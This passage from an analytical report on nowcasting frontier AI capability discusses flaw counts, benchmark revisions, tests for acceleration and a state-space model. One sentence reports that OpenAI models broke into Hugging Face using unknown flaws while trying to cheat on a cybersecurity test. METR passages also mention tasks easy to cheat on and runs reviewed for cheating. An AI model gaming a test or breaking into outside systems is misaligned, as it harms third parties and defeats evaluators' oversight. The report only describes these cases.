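The flaw count adds evidence that such abilities work on real software, but it cannot show how much the models improved. The count is the amount of searching multiplied by the yield per search, so a fivefold rise could come from five times as much searching with the same tools. Searching certainly increased. METR notes that Anthropic offered up to $100 million of Mythos Preview credits for finding and fixing flaws, and Epoch AI accepts that greater interest may explain part of the rise.

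METR's counts for individual products show how hard it is to isolate AI's contribution:

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, to date shown | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Share credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
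| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

At Microsoft, the rate more than doubled, although almost no entries credit AI. Either many people are using AI without recording it, or people are searching harder by other means. We can't tell which from the counts.

Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, has found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. As organisations fix and publish this backlog, the monthly count could keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

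An attacker still has to exploit a flaw before users install the fix. The security company VulnCheck, quoted by METR, found that the number of disclosed flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. This suggests that attackers had not kept pace with the people finding flaws, though VulnCheck warns that exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

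The poll is even weaker evidence. Its baseline dates from June, two months after the Mythos announcement, so it would miss any increase before then, and it covers individuals, not companies. Many incidents also don't involve software flaws. Verizon found in its 2026 report, summarised in Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), that attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches.

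Suppose 10% of adults report an incident and the 31% applies to them too. With 2,000 people in each poll, a change must be at least about 2 points to stand out from sampling error.

| Increase in attacks through software flaws | Share of adults reporting an incident | Would the polls detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3% | No |
| 50% | 11.6% | Probably not |
| 100% | 13.1% | Probably |

The flat result is therefore evidence against a doubling of such attacks on individuals, but very weak evidence about what AI can do. A single event can be better evidence of that. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using at least three previously unknown flaws, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This shows that the models were capable of such an attack, regardless of how few adults had noticed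 an incident.

### Which series belong in a nowcast

A useful indicator responds to capability within weeks and in a stable way. Developers' own records come closest, particularly those showing how long agents run and how often they succeed on tasks of a given length, along with counts of human interventions. A modeller would need these records regularly, from several companies, and would need to know which model staff were using. OpenAI's figures cover only part of one year at one company, which is too little to estimate a reliable loading. Until more data are available, these figures should move the nowcast only slightly.

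The rate at which maintainers accept AI-written code would be another good indicator if evaluators repeated the review on a fixed set of tasks. The raw count of software flaws found should get a low weight, and the number found per dollar of searching would deserve a higher one. Discoveries in mathematics are better used to check whether the nowcast is too low, since a major proof shows that an ability exists, but AI may also have that ability in months without one.

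Frequency of use, revenue, exploited flaws, cyber incidents and employment are better treated as outcomes to predict than as indicators of AI capability. If a modeller used the incident polls as an indicator, better defences would lower the capability estimate even though the models were as capable as before. Treated as an outcome, the same series can help officials estimate how much harm to expect from models of a given ability.

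The US Bureau of Labor Statistics usually publishes national employment figures within days of the month's end, much sooner than most data on AI appear, but employers can take years to reorganise work around a new tool. Hiring also depends on interest rates and demand, so employment could stay steady while AI improved quickly, or fall in a recession even if AI had not improved.

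## Publication lags and revisions

Measuring a nowcast's error means comparing it with a figure published later. This requires knowing which data the modeller could have had at the time and which version of the later figure to use. Economists can look up both, but the fourth premise, that someone can measure the errors afterwards, is harder to meet for AI because data have no fixed release schedule and publishers often change figures for old models.

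### From a finished model to a published score

A developer usually tries a new model internally, sometimes shares it with partners, and then releases it. Evaluators test it, and index maintainers add it once there are enough results.

Outsiders know least about the internal stage because companies rarely say when they finished a model. If Willison read OpenAI's spending figures correctly, its staff were using GPT-6 Astra by late August 2026, before anyone outside could test it. Outsiders can sometimes see the partner stage. According to Mantell and Stewart, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October. Mantell and Stewart had an ECI score for it by 23 October.

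| Model | Public release | Independent figure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | METR time horizon, 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | METR time horizon, 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | ECI, by 23 October 2026 | 10 days at most |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | ECI, by 11 November 2026 | 2 days at most |

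METR runs a model six times on each task. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and several people review any run in which the model may have cheated. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the frontier time horizon grows by about 10% during a 15-day delay and about 60% during a 77-day delay.

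The ECI is probably faster because Epoch AI can use scores that others have already published. But a model's first ECI may be based on as few as four benchmarks, and it can change as more results are added.

The ragged edge in economic data is predictable, but METR has no fixed schedule and sometimes skips a model altogether. It added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May and no other models until at least August, so a modeller who saw no figure for GPT-5.5 that summer couldn't tell whether it was late or would never be published.

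### How far academic papers trail the frontier

In *Frontier Lag*, an audit first published in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor measured the delay in academic research. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and found 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. They used an AI model to pick out the 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. For each paper, they subtracted the ECI of the most capable model tested from that of the best model available to the public at the time of the test.

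The median gap was 10.45 ECI points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. The leading ECI rose by 19 points in the 14 months after GPT-5's release. At that pace, the gap is about eight months of progress. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common choice in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of papers with readable full text give a date for testing. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers with both a stated date and a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points, but these papers may not be typical, since medical researchers give dates far more often than software researchers.

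The 14.84-point figure is the most relevant to a nowcast because it is close to the gap on the day a paper comes out. The trend is more certain than the level. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45), and it grew under every assumed delay.

A modeller can still use these papers by treating each result as evidence about the model tested, not about AI on the publication date. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general, which makes the two easy to confuse. The audit did not repeat any tests, so it can't show how many of the findings would no longer hold for a current model.

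### How GDP figures change

BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's growth, a month apart. It revises the figures each September, when it has fuller data from tax records and surveys. About every five years it also carries out a *benchmark revision*, which adds the results of the economic census and may change definitions.

Over the long run, BEA has revised its estimates of quarterly GDP growth, up or down, by an average of about half a percentage point between the first estimate and the second, and a little over one point between the first and the latest. The estimates for the three quarters used earlier to judge GDPNow changed by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 points.

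A new definition can change the level of GDP with little effect on its growth. In 2013, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis began counting research and development as investment, which raised the level of GDP by about 2.5%. It applied the new definition to earlier decades too, so long-run growth hardly changed.

Economists can study these lags and revisions because archives keep the old figures. The Philadelphia Fed's real-time dataset has vintages going back to 1965, and the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED database stores past versions of thousands of series. A researcher can look up BEA's estimate for a quarter as it stood on any given date. Researchers can also use these archives to rebuild a nowcast day by day, as Antolin-Diaz and colleagues did for 2000 to 2019.

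### Revisions to AI measures

A published figure for an AI model can change for at least six reasons:

| Change | Example | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| New results for an old model | Epoch AI adds a benchmark score | Mainly that model |
| A new fit to all the data | Epoch AI adds new models or benchmarks | Potentially every model |
| New anchors | Epoch AI pins the scale to two AI models instead of WinoGrande | Every number, but not the order of the models or the relative size of the gaps |
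| A new method | The ECI becomes Bayesian | Scores and intervals |
| Corrected tasks or answers | METR repairs a faulty scoring program | Models that the fault had helped or hurt |
| A new test set-up | METR changes its testing software | Each model by a different amount |

A change of anchors is the easiest revision to undo, because one formula converts the old numbers into the new ones. A new test set-up is the hardest, because only retesting a model reliably shows how the change affects its results.

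Epoch AI fits all the data for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) jointly and warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results. The scale is anchored by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which can enlarge such shifts at the top. Suppose new results widened the gap between these two models from 20 points to 21. To keep the gap at 20, Epoch AI would have to shrink every other distance by the same proportion. A model at 174, which is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would drop to 171.9 although nothing about it had changed.

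### How the ECI has moved

Ho and colleagues began with 38 benchmarks, and the index now uses 41. It has also moved from least squares to a Bayesian model, and in mid-November 2026 Tim H called it "newly Bayesian".

Published scores for the same models differ by two or three points. Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, while Mantell and Stewart gave 169 and 166 on 23 October. Lee's figures are probably older, because they show Astra alone in first place, and Claude Opus 5.5 later tied with it. If so, Astra's score rose by three points, equal to about two months of progress at the recent pace, and its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from two points to three. New benchmark results, a new fit or the change of method could each produce a shift of this size, and these four scores aren't enough to tell which did.

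The shift is not large compared with the index's stated uncertainty. In an earlier vintage, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro an interval nearly seven points wide. But the Bayesian model that Barry describes calculates intervals differently, so a change in their width after the switch would not by itself mean that the evidence had improved or worsened.

The new method also introduced an arbitrary choice, because Epoch AI had to pick a value to replace perfect scores and chose 99.9%. On ARC-AGI's curve alone, a score of 99.9% places a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would place it 22 points above. The effect on the final index is much smaller because the fit gives such high scores little weight, but it falls mainly on the strongest models.

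In the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the October leaders. If Epoch AI changed its method between the October and November newsletters, part of that rise could be a revision. To measure progress alone, a modeller would need scores for all the models from a single vintage.

### What METR's new tasks did to old horizons

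METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) documents a January 2026 revision of its task suite in detail. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. Of the 228 tasks in the new version, only 102 were unchanged. For 26 of the altered tasks, METR also revised its estimate of how long they take people.

| | Old suite | New suite | Change |
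|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

When METR re-estimated models' time horizons with a new task suite, older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose, so estimated progress became faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which would mean that the two suites measure slightly different things. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is weak evidence of stability because METR reused the old figures for models before 2023.

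The new horizons generally fell within the old 95% intervals. This is only limited evidence that the intervals were wide enough, because METR designed them to cover what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and much of the new suite came from the old one.

METR also changed its testing software, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To isolate the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. With the switch to Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of the difference is chance variation between runs, though o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria. When METR repeated the comparison on the new tasks with three models, the two programs gave almost the same horizons.

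METR revised its estimates again on 3 March to correct the mistake in its curve fitting. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293, close to its original 289. The February figure was therefore about 9% higher than the corrected one. Earlier documents also give different figures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's founding paper, gives o3 about 110 minutes, which matches neither suite's figure.

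These differences carry over into other calculations. Under the rule that five ECI points equal one doubling, GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gave an estimate of about 32 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The January figure of 3 hours 34 minutes gives about 50 hours. METR's November finding of about a working week lies between the two, so it can't show which starting point is better.

For a nowcast, revisions to the level matter more than revisions to the pace. Over a 90-day gap, horizons would grow by a factor of 1.77 under the old estimate of the doubling time since 2024 and by 2.02 under the new one, a difference of 14%. By comparison, the estimate of GPT-5's horizon changed by 55%.

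More revisions of this kind are likely. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Better timings would change the horizons of the strongest models most. Kinniment and colleagues introduced even longer tasks in November, so their doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) reflects a new suite as well as new models. The January figure was 89 days, but the apparent slowdown may come entirely from the change of tasks.

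### Reviews that grade the benchmarks

Errors in benchmarks are another source of revisions. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced an initiative to audit benchmarks, and later that month Mantell and Stewart reported results for eight of them. Reviewers graded one "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge the other four. This sample is too small to estimate how common serious flaws are, and reviewers may have started with the benchmarks they doubted.

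A modeller could respond to a "Flawed" grade by dropping the benchmark, treating its scores as noisier, or lowering the maximum score assumed to be achievable. Dropping it is simplest, but would remove every link between old and new models that depends on that test, and could change scores across the whole index. If reviewers also published the share of faulty questions and the direction of the error, the modeller could correct the scores instead.

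A nowcast rebuilt for September 2026 should include the flawed benchmarks at full weight, because nobody had reviewed them by then. Leaving them out would make the method look more accurate than it could have been at the time.

### Whether a past nowcast could be rebuilt

METR's records come closest to a real-time archive. METR has published data for both versions of its time horizon and a list of the dates it added each model, so a researcher could reconstruct much of what its chart showed on a given day since March 2025. A reconstruction for February 2026 would use the figures with the fitting mistake, since a modeller would have had those at the time.

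Usable snapshots of the ECI exist for particular dates. Gringras and Salahshoor froze the April 2026 version, which has 1,470 scores for about 165 models, so that later refits would not change their results. Epoch AI has also published tables of scores alongside individual articles. These snapshots are enough to check how much the index gets revised, but too few to replay a nowcast week by week. A researcher could instead refit the index using only the benchmark scores published by a chosen date. This would be a useful test of the current method on older data, but it would not recover the index values people saw at the time.

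Pretraining loss has no history of this kind. OpenAI published the losses of all 13 models on a single day in November 2026, so a rebuilt nowcast for 2024 that included them would use data no outsider had at the time.

Publishers would need few resources to keep good archives. For every score, they would need to record the test and publication dates, the benchmark version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget and the individual task results. With each update, they would save all scores and intervals, the anchors, the code and a note of which changes affected the scores. When they change method, they could publish the old and new versions side by side for a few months. Developers could add the date they finished each model, even if they released it later.

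Evaluators cannot run a new test on a model that has been withdrawn, as BEA can apply a new definition to decades of old records. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some were no longer available. It had to test two models on the new tasks with the old software before their developer withdrew them. For evaluators to re-test old models, developers would have to keep them available after retirement, or at least the few that link one generation of benchmarks to the next.

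## Telling a change of pace from noise

Many users of a nowcast care more about whether progress is speeding up than about the current level. A change of pace is harder to estimate than a level, because it requires comparing two uncertain slopes. Whether progress seems to be speeding up now also depends mainly on the newest scores in an index, which are the most likely to be revised.

### One line or two

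The usual test asks whether two joined straight lines describe a series better than one:

$$\text{score}_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\, t-\tau) + \text{error}$$

The old pace is $b$, the date of the break is $\tau$, and the change of pace after $\tau$ is $c$. If $c$ is zero, a single line describes the whole trend. The analyst estimates $c$ and divides the estimate by its standard error. If the pace has not changed, this ratio falls outside ±2 by chance about 5% of the time.

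The 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the analyst chose the break date before seeing the data. In practice, people pick the date at which the graph seems to bend, or have a program try every date and keep the best one. Testing five independent dates would give a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so a false alarm is less likely in a search over 50 dates than in 50 independent tests, but the search still needs a stricter threshold than ±2. Repeating the test every month in a nowcast further raises the chance of a false alarm.

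Breaks near the end of a series are the hardest to see. Suppose the leading ECI has been rising by 15 points a year and the pace suddenly doubles. One frontier model comes out each month, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even if the analyst knows the old trend and the break date exactly, the new pace is uncertain at first:

| Months since the break | Points gained beyond the old trend | Typical 95% interval for the new pace (old pace = 1) |
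|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | below 0 to 5.1 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 12 | 15 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

If the scatter were 4 points instead of 2, the interval after three months would run from 0.3 to 3.7. Real intervals are wider, because the analyst has to estimate the old trend and the break date too. A one-off jump of about 4 points would also look much like three months at double the pace.

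### How soon a test would notice

Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration to see how soon the method behind the ECI would detect it. They created simulated AI models whose capability rose at a constant rate until a set date and at a faster constant rate after it, along with simulated benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout. They generated noisy scores from both, estimated capability from the scores alone, and fitted two joined lines to the frontier models, estimating the break date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the new slope to the old one exceeded a threshold.

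With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the program detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took nearly as long to detect. Noise made the most difference. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline level to four times that level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

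However, the program often reported an acceleration when there was none. In simulations with a constant pace, the false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress has really sped up, and the program never misses a real acceleration. After an alarm, the probability would be

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.38} \approx 0.40$$

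An alarm would double the probability that the pace had changed, but a constant pace would still be more likely. Ho and colleagues recommend treating alarms as a reason to investigate further, and suggest methods designed for repeated testing would do better.

The simulation also left out some real difficulties. Its benchmarks got harder on a fixed schedule, whereas real designers respond to the latest models, and none of its simulated developers trained for the tests. Two to three months is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of the delay.

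### The break in 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the program on real scores, it found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. This was just under their twofold threshold, so the program would not have flagged the best-documented acceleration in AI.

Epoch AI also dates the break in the ECI to April 2024 and puts the increase in pace at 90%. In METR's time horizons, it finds an increase of 40%, starting in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier METR estimate that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, which would be a 75% increase in pace. These estimates all show progress speeding up during 2024, but by different amounts.

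In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data and checked how well the curve predicted scores over the next six months. This is a stricter test than comparing fits to past data, because a more flexible curve can fit the past better without improving predictions. Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with scores interpolated between releases, since more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

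Separate lines for reasoning models and other models best described progress on the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code, although there was little early data.

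Reasoning models could still be the cause of a change dated to April 2024, even though OpenAI did not release the first one, o1-preview, until September. The program could fit only a bend, not a jump. If scores jumped in September, it would tend to place the bend some months earlier so that the steeper line could reach the higher scores.

The size of a break also depends heavily on the period before it. In a table of ECI scores that Epoch AI published in late 2025, OpenAI's models gained 13.5 points a year from o1-preview to GPT-5.2. The pace before that depends on the starting point:

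| Starting model | Points a year, up to GPT-4o in August 2024 | Later pace compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (January 2022) | 9.7 | 1.4 times |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.3 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.2 | 6.0 times |

A line fitted to all the models would vary less than these lines between pairs of models, but someone would still have to choose where it starts. The early scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, and those 18 points are more than OpenAI's entire gain from o1-preview to GPT-5.2.

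### Anthropic's scores since October 2025

After an unusually close inspection of Anthropic, METR found that the company's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

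The 95% interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The choice of method therefore adds at least as much uncertainty as the scatter in the scores.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. EconoTimes reports that METR also considered reasons the 1.9 could be too high, including overfitting to benchmarks and Anthropic's comparatively slow progress in earlier years.

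Public ECI scores provide a rough check on the figure for all developers. The leading score rose by about 15 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025. By 23 October 2026 it had reached 169, and the pace since GPT-5 Pro was about 1.2 times the earlier one. Less than three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which raised the ratio to about 1.5. Part of that rise could come from a revision to the scores, and a conclusion that depends this much on the latest model is not yet reliable.

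METR is more confident that progress has accelerated than it is about why. It guesses that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it has no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but it rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning because of Anthropic's redactions. Cotra notes that these cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. According to METR, Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on hidden evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how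 to combine it.

Even people with access to the data can disagree about timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra's post offers an indirect check on the cause by calculating how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress:

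1. Progress comes from better training methods and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow faster, the amount of work has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
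3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times.

Informal polls of Anthropic's staff included estimates as high as twelvefold, which seems to support Cotra's figure. But METR gave the polls little weight because staff had not thought about their answers for long. Thomas Kwa's July analysis of Anthropic's code output implied that coding agents made a researcher only somewhat more than twice as productive. Unless AI's effect grew enormously between July and October, either one of these estimates is badly wrong or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

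*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, argues that OpenAI's data on its own research should also lower confidence in METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so its researchers should be getting a similar benefit. Their use of AI and output of code rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher hardly increased. This is only weak evidence against METR, because a shortage of computing power could limit the number of experiments even if each one had become more useful.

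### A jump or a steeper slope

Critics have also questioned the shape of the AECI trend. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after, could fit the public models alone. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out, and notes that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't explain the trend. dprkay's version of the graph has a jump at Mythos, and the slope after it is 1.63 times the earlier slope. When dprkay delayed the change of slope until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.69.

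If a statistical model doesn't include a jump, any jump in the data makes the new slope look steeper. The table shows three ways in which a score that used to rise by 15 points a year could gain 28.5 points in one year. The second and third include a jump halfway through the year.

| Explanation | First six months | Jump | Second six months | Expected in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
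| Pace 1.9 times as fast all year | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times as fast | 7.5 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Jump only | 7.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Another six months of scores should show whether there was only a jump, because a jump alone would leave scores about 7 points lower than the first explanation predicts. The first two explanations differ by only 2 points, about the size of the noise in the earlier example. The choice of explanation hardly matters for a nowcast that extends the trend by a month or two. It matters much more for judging whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, since a jump could come from training a larger model.

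dprkay also warns that the error bars are large enough for the apparent pattern to be noise that happens to match people's expectations. The post includes several versions of the graph with different models left out, and most of them look convincing. With so few models, someone free to choose both the models and the lines can find support for several stories.

### One speed-up per company

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), another LessWrong series, offers a rival explanation. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI and that Anthropic accelerated separately in late 2025, with each company's pace roughly doubling once. On this view, the most natural explanation is that both companies expanded reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic did so later. The frontier is not now moving four times as fast as before 2024,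 as it would be if AI-assisted research had doubled an industry pace that had already doubled in 2024.

Epoch AI's scores support the claim about Anthropic's timing:

| Anthropic models | ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | about 25 |

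Anthropic's pace hardly changed in 2024 and then nearly doubled. The last row combines scores from different vintages of the index, so its exact value is uncertain. This explanation also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers, because the industry's comparison period already includes OpenAI's faster pace.

Overall growth can also speed up without any company speeding up, if a faster-growing company gains on the others. Todd (2026) gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share increased. The leading ECI can likewise accelerate when a company with a steeper trend overtakes the leader.

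The explanation has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic released a model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its pace changed. The explanation fits that later date only if the change came from the scale of reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't observe. Second, OpenAI may have sped up twice. Its best ECI score rose somewhat faster after early February 2026 than in the ten months before. That could be noise, or it could come from the backlog in pretraining that gw describes, but an explanation with one speed-up per company does not predict it.

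AI-assisted research and reinforcement learning could both have contributed to the faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has greatly increased the amount of research work being done, but attributes some of the faster progress to reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of how much compute each company uses for reinforcement learning. If expanding that use caused the accelerations, each company's progress should have sped up soon after its own expansion began, and should slow when the expansion ends. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share of training compute is already too high to double again. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, progress should keep speeding up as the models improve, and companies with similar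 AI agents should speed up at around the same time.

Pretraining loss could help identify the cause of a speedup because, as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning were the only cause, the loss would keep falling at its old rate. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This faster fall is mild evidence that something else contributed.

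Anthropic could publish the redacted evidence once it would no longer help competitors. It could also release scores for all its internal models from the past two years, with the date it finished each one, so that outsiders could repeat METR's analysis on the complete set.

Analysts could prevent some future disputes by publishing their test in advance. They would specify which models to include, the break date, the earlier period for comparison and the ratio that counts as an acceleration, then wait six months. For example, they could fix a break date of October 2025 now and test it only on models released from December 2026, so that the data used to choose the date would not also be used to test it.

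## A combined model, its uncertainty and how to test it

A nowcast of frontier AI has to estimate the level of capability and the pace of progress together, because it uses the pace to project from the last test to today. The dynamic factor model that economists use can do this once several of its parts are changed.

### The level and the pace

The state of the model is two numbers for each month $t$. $L_t$ is the capability of the best AI model in existence, in ECI points, and $g_t$ is its growth in points a month:

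$$L_{t+1} = L_t + g_t + u_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t + v_t$$

The shock $u_t$ lets progress vary from month to month, and $v_t$ lets the underlying growth rate drift. The model estimates the level of capability and uses growth to project it forward, whereas GDP nowcasters want the growth rate itself. Epoch AI found that the leading ECI had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put $g_t$ at about 1.2 points a month.

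Evaluators test particular AI models, not the frontier itself. A developer finished each tested model on some earlier date $s$, and the model may have trailed the leader by a gap $d_m$:

$$C_m = L_s - d_m, \qquad d_m \ge 0$$

The top score on a leaderboard is partly luck, so using it alone tends to overestimate the best model's capability. If five models were equally capable and each score had a standard error of 1.9 points, the highest score would be about 2.2 points too high on average. Fitting all the leading models together avoids most of this bias.

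### Linking the evidence to the state

| Evidence | Relation to the state | What the modeller has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | $\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)) + \text{noise}$ | Slope, difficulty and noise of each benchmark |
| Pretraining loss | $\text{loss} = a_{k,t} - \lambda_k C_m + \text{noise}$ | A slope and a drifting constant for each company $k$ |
| Training compute | $g_t = q_t + \kappa\,\Delta \ln F_t$ | The value of compute, and the pace due to better methods |
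| Deployment records | $\text{record} = c + \gamma L_{t-\ell} + \text{adoption} + \text{noise}$ | The delay $\ell$, and the effect of wider use |

The benchmark equation comes from the ECI. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* uses it to infer capability from scores, as a nowcast does, and works out how precisely one score determines a model's ECI.

The constant $a_{k,t}$ in the loss equation has to drift because a company can raise capability through reinforcement learning without changing the loss. A fall in loss then moves the nowcast less, since part of the fall may reflect a change in the constant.

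Compute $F_t$ affects the pace, not the level. With this equation in the model, the drift $v_t$ applies to $q_t$, the part of the pace that comes from better methods. Ho and colleagues provide a rough value for $\kappa$ by relating capability to the logarithm of training compute within each of three families of Meta's Llama models. By their average slope, tripling compute raises capability by as much as about four months of progress at the pace they measured, or three to five months depending on the family. They also estimated that better methods alone would have produced a little over half of the yearly gain, with a plausible range of about a fifth to nine tenths. Each family had only four models, all older than today's reasoning models, so $\kappa$ should have a wide range.

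The deployment equation suits records such as the share of long tasks that agents finish without human help. Its loading $\gamma$ should start near zero because the published records are still short.

### Departures from GDP practice

The benchmark equation is nonlinear, and the Kalman filter is the best possible method only when relations are linear and the noise is normal. *Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) uses the Kalman filter as the ideal comparison for its estimates when the data meet those conditions, and a particle filter otherwise. A particle filter keeps thousands of guesses about the level and the pace. Each month it moves every guess forward with a random shock, then keeps more copies of the guesses under which the new data were likely. It can also use a result such as "at least 16 hours" by weighting each guess by the probability, under that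 guess, of a horizon above 16 hours.

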